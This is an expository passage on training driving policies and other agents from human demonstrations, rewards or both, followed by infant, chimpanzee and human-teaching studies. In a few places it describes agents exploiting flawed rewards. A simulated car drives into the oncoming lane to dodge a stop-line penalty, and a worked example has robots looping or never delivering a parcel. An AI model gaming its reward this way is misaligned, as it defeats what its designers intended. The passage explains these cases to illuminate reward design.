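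Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how much human driving data a policy needs to avoid this. They worked entirely in simulation, using scenes from a large set of real traffic recorded by Waymo, a driverless taxi company. Each scene lasts nine seconds and includes a road map and the starting positions and destinations of up to 32 road users. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, with no terms for lanes, speed or right of way.

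The method has two stages. The first is to clone a policy $\pi_H$ from recordings of expert human drivers. The second is to train a new policy $\pi$ from scratch in self-play, with a penalty for departing from the clone:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_H(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, and $\lambda$ is 0.075. Poyarkov and colleagues used the same kind of penalty for the robot arm, but here it stays at full strength throughout training.

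Suppose the clone waits at a junction 90% of the time. If the new policy waits there 80% of the time, its divergence from the clone is 0.04, but if it waits only 10% of the time, the divergence is 1.76. The penalty is therefore small for slight departures from the clone and large for reversals. When two conventions earn the same reward, the penalty steers the policy toward the one humans use. When copying the clone would cause a crash, the reward can outweigh the penalty.

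A clone trained on 30 minutes of driving completed 37% of its test drives without colliding or leaving the road. A policy trained with a reward, using that clone as its reference, completed 97%. As in DAgger, the learner gets guidance in the states it reaches itself, but here the teacher is the clone, a network whose output may be unreliable in unfamiliar states.

In the main test, the policy controlled one car in 10,000 new scenes while every other road user replayed its recorded movements. SMART, the imitation method in the table, was the strongest available, and the 52-day version had also trained on its own simulated drives.

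| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 30 hours | 3.3% | 6.8% | 1.6% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Reward only | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Reward and penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Reward and penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
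| Reward and penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Reward and penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

With the bare reward, the policy drove fast, squeezed through gaps and swerved around other cars. It finished its drives in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for a policy with the penalty. The discount factor of 0.99 per step favored speed, even though the reward had no term for it. An arrival after 3.8 seconds was worth 0.68, and one after 6.4 seconds was worth 0.53. The bare-reward policy's collisions were also more violent, with about 23% changing the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% for the policy with the penalty.

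The human data did little to reduce the total number of failed drives, however. Cars with the penalty left the road about twice as often as those with the bare reward, which offset most of the gain from having fewer collisions. The share of drives without any incident was 96.7% with the bare reward, 96.8% with 30 minutes of human driving and 97.3% with three hours. (An appendix gives an at-fault rate of 0.5–1% for the bare reward, but a separate count of 213 such collisions in 10,000 scenes agrees with the 2.1% in the table.)

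### Traffic that cannot react

A replayed car follows its recorded path even if another car is now in the way, so it may run into the back of a car that has stopped sensibly. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore count a collision as the policy's fault only if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it.

Some bias remains under this rule. The people in the recordings had left room for the human driving the original car. A policy that keeps to that driver's pace will still have that room, but one that arrives two seconds early may not, even if real drivers would have slowed down for it. The test therefore partly measures how closely a policy matches the recorded driver's timing.

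Two other results in the paper suggest that this matters. A policy trained with the reward directly among replayed cars had an at-fault rate of only 0.2–0.3% in such traffic, lower than any in the table, but it did worse among copies of itself. The second result comes from the 200 scenes in which the recorded paths crossed most often. Among replayed cars, 30 minutes of human driving cut the at-fault rate in these scenes from 4.9% to 2.6%. When a simple program that keeps a safe gap drove the other cars, 30 minutes cut the rate only from 3.8% to 2.8%, and with three hours of human driving it was 3.6%.

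The advantage over large-scale imitation also disappears in these scenes. Cornelisse and colleagues report at-fault rates of 2.1–2.8% for their method and 2.7% for imitation with 52 days of data, although they say their method stays ahead by the same margin.

Variety in the training scenes made more difference than human driving demonstrations did. With reward alone, increasing the number of training scenes from 10 to 50,000 cut the at-fault rate in the difficult scenes from 46.2% to 4.9%. The training scenes came from recorded traffic, so even the policy trained without demonstrations learned from starting points and destinations in real journeys.

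### Writing the conventions into the reward

A designer can also put the conventions into the reward. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025) trained a policy in the GIGAFLOW simulator without any recordings of human driving. It drove 1.6 billion kilometres on eight artificial maps, which the simulator stretched, sheared and flipped at random. The reward included terms for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. Each simulated driver had its own weights for these terms. Some drove cautiously and a few drove against the traffic, and the policy had to handle them with access only to the weights of the driver it was controlling.

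Without further training, this policy beat the best specialised systems on three simulated benchmarks, two of which use scenes from recorded traffic. In Waymax, one of those two, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five of these collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. They also report an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but they measured this in traffic made up of copies of the policy, which share its driving conventions.

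Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward "minimalistic", but Cornelisse and colleagues count nine terms that had to be tuned individually. The terms for lanes, lights and signs provide much of the guidance that the other method gets from half an hour of recordings. GIGAFLOW needed no demonstrations, but its designers still had to supply knowledge of how people drive.

They also had to express it correctly. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to run a real car. They tested two policies in CARLA, a simulator with scripted traffic, on maps new to both policies. On one set of routes, the two scored 29 and 30 out of 100, while GIGAFLOW's policy scored 93.

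The Tartu reward penalised a car for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane that entered the junction, so one of the policies sometimes moved into the oncoming lane and drove around it. The researchers inspected 110 of its red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this behaviour. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently. GIGAFLOW's policy hardly ever ran a red light, and Sisask and colleagues don't know why. As far as they could tell, its reward was very similar.

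Stop signs caused a different problem. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish them from give-way signs, which are much more common there, so the researchers didn't penalize the policy for not stopping at stop signs. In CARLA, the policy stopped at them only when another car was approaching. In 62% of the 117 violations the researchers watched, there was no other car or none that the policy had to respond to. In another 14%, the policy failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

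In the first group, the policy behaved as if it had learned the usual reason for stopping but not the rule. An agent that still avoids a bridge after the lion has gone does the opposite. A designer who wants cars to stop at an empty junction has to reward or demonstrate stopping there.

Cars in CARLA also respond to the controls differently than in training, and the policies made no meaningful progress there until Sisask and colleagues varied the strength of steering and acceleration by up to 10% during training. The networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and had much less training, so the reward is only one possible cause of their lower scores.

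Self-play may not be essential. *DriveZero* (2026) compares reward-trained drivers that practised among copies of themselves with ones that practised as the only learner in recorded and rule-based traffic. Self-play brought no consistent advantage in simulation, even with twice as many training updates.

### From a map to a camera

The simulated drivers of Cornelisse and colleagues, GIGAFLOW and Tartu get the positions of nearby cars directly from the simulator. A real car has to work them out from its sensors, and training a large camera-based network by reward alone takes too much practice. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) therefore first trained a small teacher by reward in self-play, using exact positions. A camera-based student then learned to copy the teacher's planned path in the states the student itself reached, as in DAgger. Finally,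 they adapted the student's vision to real camera images. The student had no reward of its own and no human driving to copy.

Rowe and colleagues compared this student with the same network trained to imitate human driving. They used two versions of the network, one that proposes a single path and one that chooses among 64.

| Test | Network | Cloned from people | Student of the reward-trained teacher |
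|---|---|---|---|
| HUGSIM (simulation rebuilt from real scenes) | One path | 20.7 | 33.2 |
| HUGSIM | 64 paths | 35.7 | 38.5 |
| NAVSIM-v2 (logged data) | One path | 25.5 | 29.5 |
| NAVSIM-v2 | 64 paths | 48.3 | 50.1 |

The student did better in every row, but the reward may not be the main reason. When Rowe and colleagues replaced the DAgger stage with ordinary cloning in their simulator, the one-path network scored 18.6 on HUGSIM, slightly below the network cloned from people. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from training in states the student reached by its own driving. Adding simulated recoveries from mistakes to the human recordings similarly raised the 64-path network's score on NAVSIM-v2 from 48.3 to 54.7, the best result of all.

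In the most difficult HUGSIM scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash, the 64-path network also scored higher when cloned from people (32.5) than as the teacher's student (21.6). Rowe and colleagues watched the drives and found that the cloned network tended to go fast, which let it outrun the attackers, while the student gave way and got stuck. Over the whole test, the cloned network collided at an average of 5.3 metres per second and the student at 2.0. The higher score in those scenes is therefore weak evidence of better driving.

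### Starting from imitation and adding a reward

Cornelisse and colleagues start from a reward and add a little human driving. Waymo researchers did the reverse in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), adding simple rewards to imitation to train a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving. They sorted simulated test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the most difficult ones, adding the reward cut failures by more than 38%.

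*SPACeR* (2025) combines extensive self-play with a large amount of human driving data. During self-play, its policies earn an extra reward for driving like a large model trained by imitation. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, SPACeR's imitation model learned from all 500,000 scenes in the Waymo collection, while theirs needed 200. They also point out that pedestrians and cyclists replayed recorded human movements during SPACeR's training, so the imitation model may not be the only source of its human-like driving.

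### What cars on the road can show

None of these comparisons took place on a real road, where Waymo's taxis have driven far more than any experiment could. Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reported the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

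In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to get past police who were holding back traffic. The department called the company's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The California restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*.

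The ban is consistent with the safety record, because the crash rate is an average over many kinds of road and a car can enter a closed lane without hitting anyone. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted from the incidents. A low crash rate is good evidence that the cars seldom hurt people, but it doesn't show whether they stay out of lanes closed by cones or avoid overtaking a police car that is slowing traffic on purpose.

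Neither the record nor the incidents can tell us which way of teaching works better. A closed lane could defeat a car trained in either way:

- Human drivers rarely enter closed lanes, so recordings would contain few examples of a driver getting back out of one.
- A reward can penalise entering a closure only if the training simulator contains closures. Rowe and colleagues' simulator, for example, draws road users as boxes and lanes as strips, and can't represent debris or unusual obstacles.
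- The driving policy might be sound, and the fault might lie in the sensors, the map or a hand-written rule.

Waymo's published research combines imitation with reward, but outsiders don't know how much each contributes to the cars in service. The 82% is just as hard to attribute to training, because a Waymo car also differs from a human driver in its sensors and attention.

To separate the causes, someone would have to keep the car, sensors and map the same, train one version without recordings and another without a reward, and send both through the same closures. Doing this on public roads would be reckless. Waymo could do it in simulation by rebuilding the incidents from its logs. But if the simulated police cars and construction vehicles only replayed their recorded movements, they couldn't react to a car that behaved differently from the original.

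## Experiments with people as learners and teachers

In 2002, three psychologists ran an experiment with infants that came close to testing whether a learner stops copying an action when the teacher's reason for it is removed. The constraint experiments did not test this.

### The lamp and the blanket

György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 27 infants, about 14 months old, an adult who switched on a touch lamp by bending down and pressing it with her forehead. One group saw her do this with her hands free on the table, while the other saw her pretend to be cold and hold a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, the infants got to play with the lamp. Nine of the 13 who had seen her hands free (69%) pressed it with their heads, compared with three of the 14 who had seen her hands occupied (21%). All the infants also pressed the lamp with their hands.

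A learner that copied movements would use its head in both groups, and one that cared only about the light would use its hand in both. The infants seemed to do neither. On the original interpretation, they saw that the blanket kept the adult from using her hands, a reason that didn't apply to them because their own hands were free. When the adult's hands were also free, they assumed that using the head must have some advantage.

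Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suggest a simpler explanation, that the blanket distracted the infants from the head movement. They repeated the original conditions with 28 infants and got much the same result. For another 15 infants, the adult put the blanket on at the start of a five-minute game and kicked the ball because her hands were busy. By the time she reached the lamp, the blanket was no longer new, and 73% of these infants used their heads. Infants who were reasoning about her constraint should rarely have copied her, since they had had five minutes to notice that she couldn't use her hands. The reverse test was less clear. When the adult's hands were free but red smiley faces stood on the table, 53% of infants copied her, which didn't differ significantly from either original condition.

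Paulus and colleagues argued in 2011 that infants copy an action more readily when the adult's posture matches their own. An infant who leans over to touch a lamp with its head puts its hands on the table for support, as the adult did only when her hands were free. Infants often copied an adult who rested her hands on the table with a ball in each, and copied less when her hands were in the air or under a buttoned blanket. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that infants may have taken the hidden hands for occupied ones and may not know what a button does. (Zmyj also worked on the distraction study, which is awkward for the posture theory too. The adult's hands were holding the blanket, and most infants who had got used to it copied her anyway.)

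Another, more general doubt is whether infants could do the reasoning. Paulus (2012), in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, points out that they would have to work out what the adult was able to do, relate her body to their own and consider an action she didn't take. In an experiment that Paulus cites, children aged two and a half had difficulty choosing a suitable helper, for example someone with two hands to carry a basket with two handles. But choosing a helper may well be harder than noticing that someone's hands are full.

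Two of the original researchers have since changed their account. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely admit that the old account was close to unfalsifiable, because it counted both copying and not copying as rational. They repeated the experiment with 69 infants and varied whether the adult addressed them. The original difference returned when she made eye contact and called the infant by name, but disappeared when she did the same thing across the room without looking at the infant. The researchers now think that being addressed leads infants to expect a lesson, and that infants treat using the head as part of that lesson unless the blanket explains why the adult did it. In that case, the lesson is only that touching the lamp turns it on.

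Some details support this. Only one of 14 infants copied the adult when she stopped just short of the lamp and it stayed dark, so being addressed wasn't enough to make them copy. Most of the infants who used their heads touched the lamp with the mouth, nose or cheek, or only leaned towards it, which suggests they had learned "use your head" rather than a particular movement.

Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues (2017), in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, tested 63 children and found no difference. The adult covered her hands with the blanket but gave no sign of being cold, so the children may not have known why she covered them. The table shows how many children in each study used their heads.

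| Study | Hands free | Hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 9 of 13 | 3 of 14 |
| Beisert and colleagues | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| The same, infants used to the blanket | – | 11 of 15 |
| Király and colleagues, adult addresses the infant | 11 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| The same, adult ignores the infant | 5 of 17 | 8 of 18 |
| Heimann and colleagues | 12 of 26 | 17 of 37 |

Several laboratories have replicated the original difference, but it is fragile, and the groups are small. It is reasonable to conclude that infants don't copy everything they see and that the way an adult presents an action affects what they learn from it. It is still unclear whether they understand the adult's constraint. One study of 12-month-olds comes closer to settling this. The infants copied selectively when the adult's hands were tied to the table, but not when they were only covered. Tying the hands gives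 the infant a visible reason why the adult doesn't use them, without a strange outfit.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Older children often copy more than they need to. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, used a puzzle box with a reward inside. An adult removed a bolt on top of the box and pushed a stick into the hole beneath it, where it only hit a barrier. She then opened a door at the front and got the reward out with the stick. The box came in an opaque version and a transparent one, which let anyone watching see that the steps at the top did nothing.

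Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda took part, six starting with the opaque box and six with the transparent one. Those that started with the opaque box put the stick in the useless top hole in a median of 59% of their insertions, which fell to 6% with the transparent box. For those that started with the transparent box, the median was 0% and rose only to 8% with the opaque one. This second group had apparently worked out that the top hole was useless and applied this to a box they couldn't see into.

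Chimpanzees naturally poke sticks into holes, so these ones may have copied only where to poke. But they also tended to copy how the adult opened the door. Chimpanzees that had seen her lift the door lifted it 96% of the time, compared with 33% for those that had seen her slide it. In separate tests, the same chimpanzees usually chose a rake that could reach the food over one that couldn't, and avoided one that a transparent barrier would block.

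The 16 children, aged three and four, copied the useless steps with both boxes. The experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room, because children in a pilot study had said the game was about copying.

The chimpanzees' change of method is good evidence that they understood something about the box, but the children's copying isn't evidence that they failed to understand it. Király and colleagues cite a study by Kenward (2012) in which preschoolers copied steps they had already found to be unnecessary, because they thought those steps were part of the proper way to do the task. They also cite a study showing that this habit, which psychologists call over-imitation, has limits. Four-year-olds stopped copying useless steps when the objects didn't touch.

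The children were right to copy the steps at the top if the adult meant them as a ritual, but if the steps were wasted effort, the chimpanzees were right to skip them. Like the chimpanzees, the simulated cars that drove through stop signs at empty junctions skipped a step that served no practical purpose there, although traffic law requires it. A cloned policy would also reproduce the useless steps, but only because its training loss counts them like any other recorded action.

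### Doing a task and showing it

Studies of teachers are more directly relevant to artificial learners, because people also provide the signals machines learn from. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a demonstrator is simply doing the task. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) asked what changes when the demonstrator is trying to teach.

In their model, the teacher imagines an observer who watches a demonstration $j$, assumes that the teacher is just doing the task, and works out how probable each reward is. The teacher then favours demonstrations that would lead this observer to the true reward $R$:

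$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{observe}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher prefers the clearer demonstrations.

Suppose two equally long routes lead to a goal. One crosses an orange tile and the other crosses only white tiles. White is always safe, and orange is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A person who is just doing the task takes each route half the time if orange is safe, and crosses the orange tile 2% of the time if it is dangerous. The table compares this person with one who is showing the task, at $\alpha = 2$.

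| | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses orange when it is safe | 50% | 89% |
| Crosses orange when it is dangerous | 2% | 0.3% |
| After seeing the white route, chance that orange is dangerous | 66% | 90% |

The last row applies to a learner that knows which kind of demonstrator it is watching. If it mistakes a deliberate lesson for ordinary behaviour, it learns less than it could. Mistaking ordinary behaviour for a lesson is worse, because the learner will then be 90% sure that orange is dangerous when it should be only 66% sure, and may avoid a safe floor.

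Ho and colleagues tested the model in two experiments, each with 60 people recruited online. In the first, people moved across a grid to one of three goals. Half had to reach the goal, and half had to show a partner where it was. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people took the route that best distinguished the goal from the others. Out of three attempts per goal, those showing a partner took that route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for those who only had to reach the goal. The teachers took the clearer route more often even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

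The second experiment used orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each color was either safe to cross or carried a penalty. The teachers knew that their partner would apply the lesson to a different grid. They went out of their way to cross several kinds of safe tile and often walked back and forth between them. On average, they made 1.38 return visits to tiles they had already crossed, compared with 0.10 for people who were just doing the task.

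The researchers then gave both sets of demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumed that everyone was just doing the task. It still recovered the true reward more accurately from the people who were showing. This is promising for a designer who plans to carry over a reward, although the researchers didn't test the recovered rewards in new grids. Cloning the teacher is riskier, because the walking back and forth was meant for an observer and a cloned policy would reproduce it as part of the task.

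### Rewards as messages

People also seem to use rewards to communicate. In *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) found that people tend to use rewards to tell a learner whether its last action was right. A learner that tries to collect as much reward as possible may then go in loops.

For example, suppose a robot is three steps from a door. Its teacher gives it 1 for each step towards the door and takes away 0.5 for each step back. At $\gamma = 0.9$, walking straight to the door is worth 2.71. Stepping forwards and backwards for ever is worth

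$$\frac{1 - 0.9 \times 0.5}{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 2.89$$

so the robot never needs to arrive. If each step back cost 1, the loop would be worth only 0.53. A person would understand both sets of numbers in the same way: forwards is right and backwards is wrong. The sizes matter only to a learner that adds them up.

The teacher here understands the goal. A learner that treated each number as feedback on its last action would walk to the door under either scheme. Potential-based shaping also prevents the loop, because any reward the robot gains on the way round is cancelled by the time it gets back to where it started. But few people would think to score a robot this way without being taught.

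### When words work better

A teacher can also explain the task. In *Show or Tell?* (2023), Sumers, Ho and colleagues had people teach each other concepts with either words or demonstrations, and found that words worked better for complex concepts. Words let a teacher name the feature that matters, such as a colour or a shape, while a learner shown an example has to guess which of its features the teacher had in mind.

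Each of the three tile colours can be safe or dangerous, which gives eight possible combinations, and "only purple is dangerous" is one of them. A demonstrator can walk over orange and cyan tiles to show that they are safe, but can convey the danger of purple only by staying off it, and someone in a hurry might also do that.

This works only if the learner connects the words with the right things. A robot that can't tell purple from orange gains little from being told which one is dangerous. The language models that learned two different values from the same cheese conversations already had the words they needed, because their earlier training included text about affordability and patriotism.

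### Writing goals and rewards

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, presented at that year's Reinforcement Learning Conference, compared two ways of expressing what a person wants in a form that a machine can optimise. A goal was a list of facts that had to be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is at the desk". A reward was a table of scores for taking particular actions while particular facts were true. The study therefore compared two kinds of explicit specification, and neither involved demonstrations by the participants.

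In the main experiment, 15 people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward that would produce the behaviour they had seen. The researchers checked the goals against a correct list and computed what an agent would do with each reward. Another 15 people were given a goal or reward and picked the video that matched it from a set of three. Most of these 30 people had never taken a course on AI.

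| Task | People | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write it | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Write it, with videos that highlight facts that stop being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Write it, scoring facts but not actions (suitcase only) | 15 | 67% | 67% |
| Predict the behaviour | 15 | 93% | 91% |

The top row probably overstates the advantage of rewards. People often listed facts that were true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot put the suitcase down at the end. This made the goal impossible to achieve, but it did less damage to a reward, which can include points for steps along the way. When the videos made it obvious which facts had stopped being true, the difference almost disappeared, but that follow-up had only five participants.

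The researchers had expected goals to be easier to get right than rewards, but found no evidence that they were. However, 87% of participants in the main experiment said that goals were easier to specify. Rewards took 81% longer and had an average workload rating of 12.7 out of 20, compared with 9.4 for goals.

Rani and colleagues checked each reward only in the scene it was written for, so we can't tell from their results how well the rewards would transfer. More than a third of the rewards in the main experiment were correct but contained more scores than necessary, and the extra scores might matter in another scene. The tasks were also simple and predictable, and the agents couldn't get stuck in loops, which is the problem that points for intermediate steps are most likely to cause.

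Experts also have trouble designing rewards. Booth and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, found that specialists in reinforcement learning tend to adjust a reward until one algorithm does well with it, and that this reward may not suit a different algorithm or even the same one with different settings. The specialists also tend to judge how good each situation is by itself, although the algorithm maximises the total reward over time.

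Suppose a designer gives a robot a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel, which ends the task, and 0.1 for every step it holds one, since holding a parcel is better than not having picked it up. With a discount factor of 0.8, holding the parcel forever is worth 0.5, so the robot delivers it. At 0.99, holding it forever is worth 10, so the robot never delivers it.

If designers fit their rewards to a particular algorithm, inverse reward design would have to account for that algorithm as well as the environment the designers had in mind. The 0.1 reward is good evidence that the designer wanted the robot to pick up the parcel, but not that the designer wanted the robot to keep it.
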